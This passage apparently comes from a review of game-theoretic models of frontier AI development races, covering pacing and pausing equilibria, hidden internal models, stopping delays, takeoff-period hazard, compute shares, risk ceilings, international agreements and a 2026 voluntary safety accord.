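| 0.6 | Pause, then pace | 1.2 | 90% |
| 0.7 | Race forever | Never | 100% |

The first five rows have the same steady state, in which both firms pace along the threshold with a hazard rate of zero. All of their risk comes earlier, while safety is catching up. Doubling the starting distance quadruples the cumulative hazard, because the wait is twice as long and the average hazard rate during it is twice as high. Firms that start 0.6 above the threshold have only a one in ten chance of reaching safety, even if they agree to pace. Comparing only the equilibria would miss this risk, because pacing is safe in equilibrium and racing is not.

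Pausing reduces the chance of disaster at every distance. Firms that start at 0.3 have a 44% chance of disaster if they pause, which takes 0.6 units of time. If they race instead, they have an 82% chance over the same period, and their danger keeps rising afterward.

Whether a leader on the threshold paces can also depend on the size of its lead. In the same example, it paces with a lead of 0.1 but races forever with a lead of 0.3, at which it earns about two and a half times as much as the follower. This reverses the result of the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, where a large lead lets a team be careful and still win. Here, a leader that paces must wait for the follower to catch up before the follower will pace too, and a larger lead makes that wait longer. If the effective hazard is above the second cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead is.

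### How likely disaster is by a given date

Firms might also respond to everything that has happened so far, which allows many more equilibria. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore gives an upper limit, which holds in all of these equilibria, on the probability of disaster by any chosen date for firms that start level on the threshold. This limit requires r to be greater than α and g to be greater than one half.

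The argument starts from the minimum payoff a firm can guarantee itself, which is at first the value of racing. The firm can also pause and let its rival lead. Because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster, its caution protects the paused firm and raises that minimum. The rival can then reason the same way, and repeating this reasoning raises the guaranteed minimum towards a limit.

Early danger reduces the profits that firms can expect. For any date, there is therefore a largest cumulative hazard that still leaves enough expected profit to give both firms their guarantees. If that ceiling is Λ, then

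probability of disaster by that date ≤ 1 − e^(−Λ).

A bound for every date is unusual in this literature and describes a transition better than a long-run probability does. But it isn't always informative. For their phase diagram, Fudenberg and Koh use g = 0.9 and a hazard rate of 4.8 × D. With those numbers, the bound is no lower than the cumulative hazard of racing throughout, which gives a 21% chance of disaster after one unit of time and 62% after two. The bound can be lower than this only if racing would hurt the firms much more than it does in that example.

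Cooperation can also increase the risk. If profits grow fast enough and the hazard is constant above the threshold, both firms can expect more profit from letting each other make risky advances in turn than from pacing, which would keep them in the safe zone.

### Models that a rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability. In practice, a laboratory may use an AI model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and each firm sees only what its rival has deployed.

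If the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, a simple threat can sustain pacing: each firm paces until it sees the other break away, and then races forever. With a lag, a cheating firm can race unseen for L units of time and build up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers are α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, as before. The paper's formula for cheating then becomes

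value of cheating = 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, compared with 0.4 for pacing. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, by which time the cheating firm is 0.30 ahead. At longer lags, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The model's unit of time does not correspond to a set number of months, so 0.61 is not an estimate of how much secrecy the AI industry can tolerate.

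Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transparency makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't ensure it, because racing is an equilibrium in this version of the model whatever the lag. This version still assumes that a new capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it, so it leaves out harm from internal use, the subject of a METR report that the paper cites. If internal models are dangerous, secrecy also exposes both firms to a hazard that one of them doesn't know about.

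### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh released shortly before, has no safety threshold. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. Until then, the more advanced firm determines the hazard rate, and a firm that stops first remains exposed to its rival's risk-taking.

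If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the final level of technology lies between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting level. The upper limit is where two tied firms would each stop if they believed the other's technology would not change. A firm gains from continuing as long as its own progress raises its profits at a faster rate than the hazard rate, so the upper limit is where the two rates are equal.

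Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. The other firm would gain nothing by continuing alone.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology, and the hazard rate is 0.2 × e^(0.4x) at technology level x. With moderate rivalry, the limits are 1.91 and 3.47. The table compares these limits with the stopping point the firms would choose under a binding agreement.

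| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.47 | 78% |

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms stop at the upper limit. The hazard rate is then zero, as it would be at the other two stopping points.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Next, Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first now keeps falling behind, and the danger continues, until its rival learns of the stop.

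In the main example, the hazard rate is 1 and both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other do so. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium. At exactly 15 units, a firm that stops first has a 94% chance of a disaster before its rival finds out. It is only just willing to take that chance, because in the other 6% of cases the rival stops too, which is worth much more than racing.

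In some equilibria, faster news doesn't make the firms stop immediately. Each may prefer to wait until it hears that the other has stopped. In this war of attrition, both firms pass the upper limit while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay, but the constant can be large. With an average delay of 0.01 in the main example, their bound on the expected overshoot is about 0.18, or 18 times the delay. At a hazard rate of 1, that bound allows up to an 18% chance of disaster from the overshoot alone.

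Better monitoring can even make things worse if firms suspect that their rival is of a type that will never stop. Quick news makes it easier to keep racing until the rival has proved that it will stop. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the paper's example, a firm believes that there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Whether the firms can stop then depends on how long news takes:

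| Average delay | Possible outcomes if both firms are in fact rational |
|---|---|
| 3 | Both stop immediately, or both race forever |
| 1 | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| 0.5 | At most a 90% chance that both race forever |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 removes the good outcome, and a further cut brings it back.

This result matters less for policy than it might seem to. If each firm has only an 8% chance of being rational, the chance that both are is below 1%. In all other cases, at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain however good the monitoring is. With these parameters, faster news does harm only if a firm is at least 88% sure that its rival will never stop. Below that level, faster news either helps or leaves the possible outcomes unchanged.

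### Relaxing the assumptions

Permanent stopping makes the most difference in *Racing to Ruin* when combined with the assumption that stopping ends the danger. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rate stay at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger, and the condition for the upper limit becomes

growth of profit from own progress = (rate at which the hazard rises) / (r + hazard rate).

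In the prize example, the left side is 0.8 for tied firms and the right side cannot exceed 0.4, so the upper limit of 3.47 disappears. If the hazard rate doesn't rise, two tied firms that gain from their own progress have no reason to stop, however dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* therefore applies better to experiments that carry a one-time risk than to systems that stay dangerous for as long as they exist.

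Both papers focus on two firms. The reasoning behind the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms, as long as each can see all the others stop. Pacing looks harder to extend to more than two. The danger to everyone depends on the most capable firm, so a single firm that keeps racing can undo the restraint of all the others once it passes them. A leader considering a slowdown would have to predict whether any of its followers will keep racing after they catch up.

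In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. In practice, a pause could speed it up if laboratories moved their researchers to safety work, or slow it down if safety researchers need newer models to study. For tied firms that start 0.3 above the threshold in the earlier example, the chance of disaster during a pause is 44%. It would fall to 32% if the pause raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, and rise to 68% if the pause lowered g to 0.25. The model doesn't let firms choose to spend more on safety, so it can't show whether competition would reduce that spending.

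Assuming that development is free makes racing more attractive. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.4, a level at which firms can't keep pacing if development is free. If racing costs 10% of profits and pacing at half the speed costs 5%, the value of racing falls from 0.417 to 0.375 and the value of pacing falls from 0.4 to 0.38. Breaking away then no longer guarantees a firm more than it would earn by pacing. Pacing would also be easier if firms cared about the harm a disaster does to others, since in the model they lose only their own profits.

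The least noticeable assumption is that the threshold is perfectly safe and that both firms know where it is. If the hazard rate on the threshold were 0.05 instead of zero, the value of pacing would fall only from 0.4 to 0.392, so the firms would have almost as much reason to pace as before. But a disaster would eventually be certain, after 20 units of time on average. The firms would have no reason to care, because at a discount rate of 3, profits that far ahead are worth practically nothing to them.

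## A takeoff period with an end date

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a race with an endpoint, unlike the races in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Labs cross a "takeoff period" that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calculates how long the labs take to reach the end and how likely a catastrophe is before they do. Because the period is finite, the model needs no steady state.

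### Compute, capability, knowledge and hazard

Compute (K) doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Each lab spends a share x of its compute on capability research and a share s on safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Capability (F) goes from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and S is safety knowledge. With time t in months,

K = 2^(t/6)

rate of change of F = φ(F) × √(xK)

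rate of change of S = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%))

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of change of F] × e^(−S).

Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. In the last equation, a year of normal safety learning cuts both state risk (h) and step risk (k) to about 36% of what they would have been.

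At full speed, a lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three to cover the second half. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last three months. The lab therefore has a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and, if it survives them, a 65% chance in the last three.

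### The value of a month

A month of delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard of everything still to come. It also adds a month of state risk from the current model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives the balance for a lab that pauses briefly and then continues exactly as it would have done:

value of a month = monthly safety learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

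At the start of the period, monthly learning is 0.086 and the hazard still ahead is 1.386, so pausing for a month reduces the hazard ahead by 0.119. The pause itself adds only 0.002 of hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. The table applies the formula to later dates on the full-speed path.

| Month in which the pause begins | Hazard saved by learning | Hazard added by waiting | Value of a month |
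|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value turns negative just before month 16, because by then the current model is very dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

In the race, labs can't pause, and each chooses one research share for the whole period. Gan therefore defines the value of a month as the extra cumulative hazard from a slightly larger share, divided by the months it saves. At a share of 50%, arriving a month later reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through learning and increases it by about 0.026 through exposure, a net reduction of roughly 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger, so the value would be negative at every share.

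### Why a racing lab won't wait

Three labs compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth as much as their three businesses combined. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all three. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

Suppose one lab considers arriving a month later than the other two. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times the lab's expected payoff, so that costs another 2.5%. In return, its own development becomes safer, but that is only a third of the total hazard. The lab therefore waits only if

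(value of a month) / 3 ≥ 2.75%,

which means that the value of a month must be at least 8.3%. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle. For N labs, with discount rate r, the formula is

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates (0.075 per month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half).

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so none falls behind and the whole hazard falls rather than a third of it. The only loss from delay is discounting, so the hurdle is 0.25% a month, one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

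| Case | Research share | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule here maximizes the labs' joint payoff and ignores harm to everyone else. Even with a research share of 0.06%, the labs end up with over three times as much research compute as a racing lab had at the start, because total compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. This growth requires compute to keep doubling every six months for nearly six years while labs use hardly any of it to build better models, which seems optimistic.

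The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 10.6% with four. Each new lab in this model brings its own compute, unlike in the one-shot model, where the pool of resources is fixed.

Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Gan finds that open source would remove the incentive to race if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

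### Where the numbers come from

The first row of the table is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan then set κ so that racing labs would choose a 50% share. The model's results are the other three rows and the strength of the incentive needed to explain such a fast race. Gan also assumed that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, so the concentration of danger in the last three months isn't a finding either.

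Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. In the 75% case, making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap if this change is made first, but only 39% if each lab already counts all the hazard from its own research, for an average of 65%. In the 25% case the average is 44%, and the hazard that labs impose on each other matters more than the prize.

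For some inputs, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium:

- a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months
- a full-speed chance of catastrophe below about 11.8%
- a state-risk share of the full-speed hazard above about 79%
- safety research so weak that a 12-month pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%.

A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better by slowing almost to zero or by racing as fast as it can. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, the labs still race. All three spend 95% of their compute on capability research and finish in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe.

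The 11.8% limit matters because the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. Those surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But at a 10% risk, a month of delay is worth so little that labs would exceed a 50% share even without a prize for speed.

### One choice for the whole race

The hazard in this model changes every month, but each lab commits to one research share at the beginning and keeps to it even in month 16, when the danger is far higher. Safety research stays at 5% of compute however dangerous the latest AI is. Labs can't respond to a rival's lead, and their income from customers doesn't affect their choices. The danger ends at the second milestone, on the assumption that an AI this capable, if still under control, can help make its successors safe.

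These restrictions make the race solvable, but they rule out most of the ways a lab or regulator might use the same amount of time. In Gan's papers, all the paths in the next table end at month 30, a year later than they would at full speed.

| Path to month 30 | Research share | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed until the hazard reaches a monthly ceiling, then slower | 50%, then less | 5%, then more | 65% |
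| Constant slowdown | 7.7% | 5% | 47% |
| 12-month pause at the start | 0%, then 12.5% | 5% | 40% |
| The same pause, with research compute moved to safety | 0%, then 12.5% | 55%, then 5% | 15% |
| The same pause, with all spare compute used for safety | 0%, then 12.5% | 100%, then 87.5% | 2% |

After a year's pause, compute has quadrupled, so 12.5% of it is enough to repeat the full-speed path. (Gan used the 40%, another input, to set the productivity of safety research.) The second and third paths use the same safety share and end on the same date, but the third is safer only because the delay comes first. The last path is by far the safest, but customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

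### When a pause should come

In Gan's baseline, the value of a month is highest at the start, so pausing immediately is best, even though most of the danger comes at the end.

The AI Futures Project instead recommends focusing most on slowing down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It prefers risk limits to fixed compute shares partly because fixed shares cause most of their delay while capabilities are low.

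Much of this disagreement is about how well safety knowledge carries over from weak models to strong ones. Gan finds that an immediate 12-month pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of the knowledge becomes useless during the period, the best start moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. Waiting for better research tools therefore gains little in these examples, and a pause that begins too late does harm.

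An early pause can help even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab can then move through the dangerous levels faster and spend less time exposed to state risk. In the 75% scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this way, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. But if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the unused compute could cause even an early pause to raise the chance of catastrophe.

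Early safety work can also help without a pause. In a paper on dividing compute, Gan models a plan that takes extra safety compute from customers, mostly early in the period, and delays no milestone. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Customers lose services equal to about two months of their average use.

Whether the safety compute should come from customers depends on what happens to research compute after the race. If research compute can serve customers immediately, they lose a lot from delay, so taking the safety compute from them now does less harm than taking it from capability research. If customers would get less than about 64% of all compute after the race, taking some of the safety compute from capability research does less harm.

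### A monthly ceiling and a limit on total risk

The AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors could hold each company's risk below a set level, such as 1% a month. Gan's version limits the combined hazard of three companies to 0.0492 a month. At full speed, the companies reach that limit in month 13.

A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling has already accumulated a hazard of about 0.20. It stays at the ceiling for about 17 months, which adds 0.83 and brings the total to 1.03, the source of the 65% chance of catastrophe in the table. A lab that starts with a year of safety research and uses all its spare compute for safety obeys the same ceiling and finishes on the same date, but its chance of catastrophe is 2%. Both labs would pass an assessment that checked only whether each month's hazard was within the ceiling.

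Over 30 months, the ceiling guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe won't exceed 77%, which is higher than the 75% at full speed. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the probability directly. For example, a limit of 0.105 would keep the probability to 10%, and labs could decide when to use up their allowance. Such a limit would be difficult to enforce for a different reason. A lab that had used up its allowance couldn't comply just by stopping research, because its existing models would still add state risk.

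Either limit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Before any safety work, the final model's state risk is 57 times Gan's ceiling. Even if all compute went to safety research, reducing the risk to the ceiling would take 17.2 months. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take over 34 months. A regulator who also wanted the race to end by month 30 would then have to either miss that date or allow risk above the ceiling.

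### When a follower keeps racing

The one-year limit on delay comes from an estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* replaces that fixed deadline with a follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's, and a catastrophe in either country harms both.

If only one country adopted the common rule's 0.06% research share, it would lose its lead after about 14 months, so the 69-month takeoff isn't an option for it. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe in either country under other policies. In the first column of results, the danger ends everywhere when one country finishes, while in the second, each country remains dangerous until it finishes itself.

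| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader slows only at a monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses 5% for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

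The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it delays the leader when capability is already high, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. With the follower included, the total chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

The two columns differ so much that the assumption about what happens after first arrival matters more than most of the policies. First arrival would end the danger if, for instance, the winner could use its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. If the winner can't do this, a pause by the leader achieves very little.

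A pause by both countries works better but becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, even though neither country's capability has changed during the pause.

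In Gan's example of this problem, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection in time is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Achieving that chance in less time requires more intensive monitoring, and no country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement compared with racing. Monitoring costs 1.46 at month 18 and would cost 1.80 at month 24. The cost reaches 1.5 at about month 19, when the agreement fails. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32.

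These dates depend on invented payoffs. The time to respond shrinks regardless of the payoffs, but only because compute keeps growing during the pause. An agreement that also limited new data centres would make it shrink more slowly.

### An accord on safety but not on speed

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

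The accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor.

The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab therefore gains as much from speed as before, and its hurdle stays at 8.3% a month. Better audits might still lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

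This is a fair criticism of relying on the accord alone, but Gan's model can't represent everything an audit might do. If an auditor found a serious flaw, the board might delay the next training run until engineers had fixed it. Labs in the model can't slow down in response to a newly discovered danger because they choose their speed only once.

### Laws that begin after 18 months

Congress is considering stronger measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole race in Gan's scenario.

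Suppose they include the power to limit speed, and the government uses it on the first day to order a 12-month pause in which labs move their research compute to safety. Gan's formula for pauses gives the following results in the 75% scenario.

| When the law passes | When the pause begins | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months before the takeoff | Month 0 | 15% |
| 12 months before | Month 6 | 19% |
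| 6 months before | Month 12 | 31% |
| 3 months before | Month 15 | 50% |
| 1 month before | Month 17 | 81% |
| On the first day of the takeoff | After the race | 75% |

A law that passes a year before the takeoff does nearly as well as one that is ready on the first day, so the 18 months needn't make the law ineffective. But the results worsen quickly if the law passes later than that. If it passes only a month before the takeoff, an automatic pause does more harm than having no law, because it holds labs at a very dangerous level. A regulator starting that late would need to consider the risk of existing models as well as the speed of new ones. Labs could also hurry to finish before the law took effect, which would worsen the results in the later rows.

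### The assumed pace and the measured one

No one can yet measure the takeoff period, so the best available comparison is with the progress leading up to it. Members of the AI Futures Project put the median arrival of the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030.

According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), AI models in March 2025 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take skilled people about an hour. They now have the same success rate on tasks that take up to 27 hours, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks. This task length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

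At that rate, 18 months would bring five doublings, from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. That pace makes an 18-month takeoff plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Gan's capability scale can't be converted to hours and software tasks cover only part of what a top scientist does.

Gan's path steepens toward the end because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If capability instead rose in proportion to the number of doublings, and the doubling time stayed constant, labs would be halfway up Gan's scale after nine months rather than 15, and three quarters of the hazard would fall in the last nine months rather than the last three. Regulators would then have more time to react to dangerous models. METR's figures may show some acceleration, since the rise from one hour to 27 averages one doubling every 4.2 months, but the change of tasks makes that comparison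 unreliable.

The takeoff could also be shorter than Gan assumes. The median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model range from nine to 18 months, so Gan's baseline is at the slow end, and part of the range is below the 13 months at which the fit fails. In a nine-month takeoff, a law with an 18-month delay would have no effect before the race ended unless it passed more than nine months before the race began.
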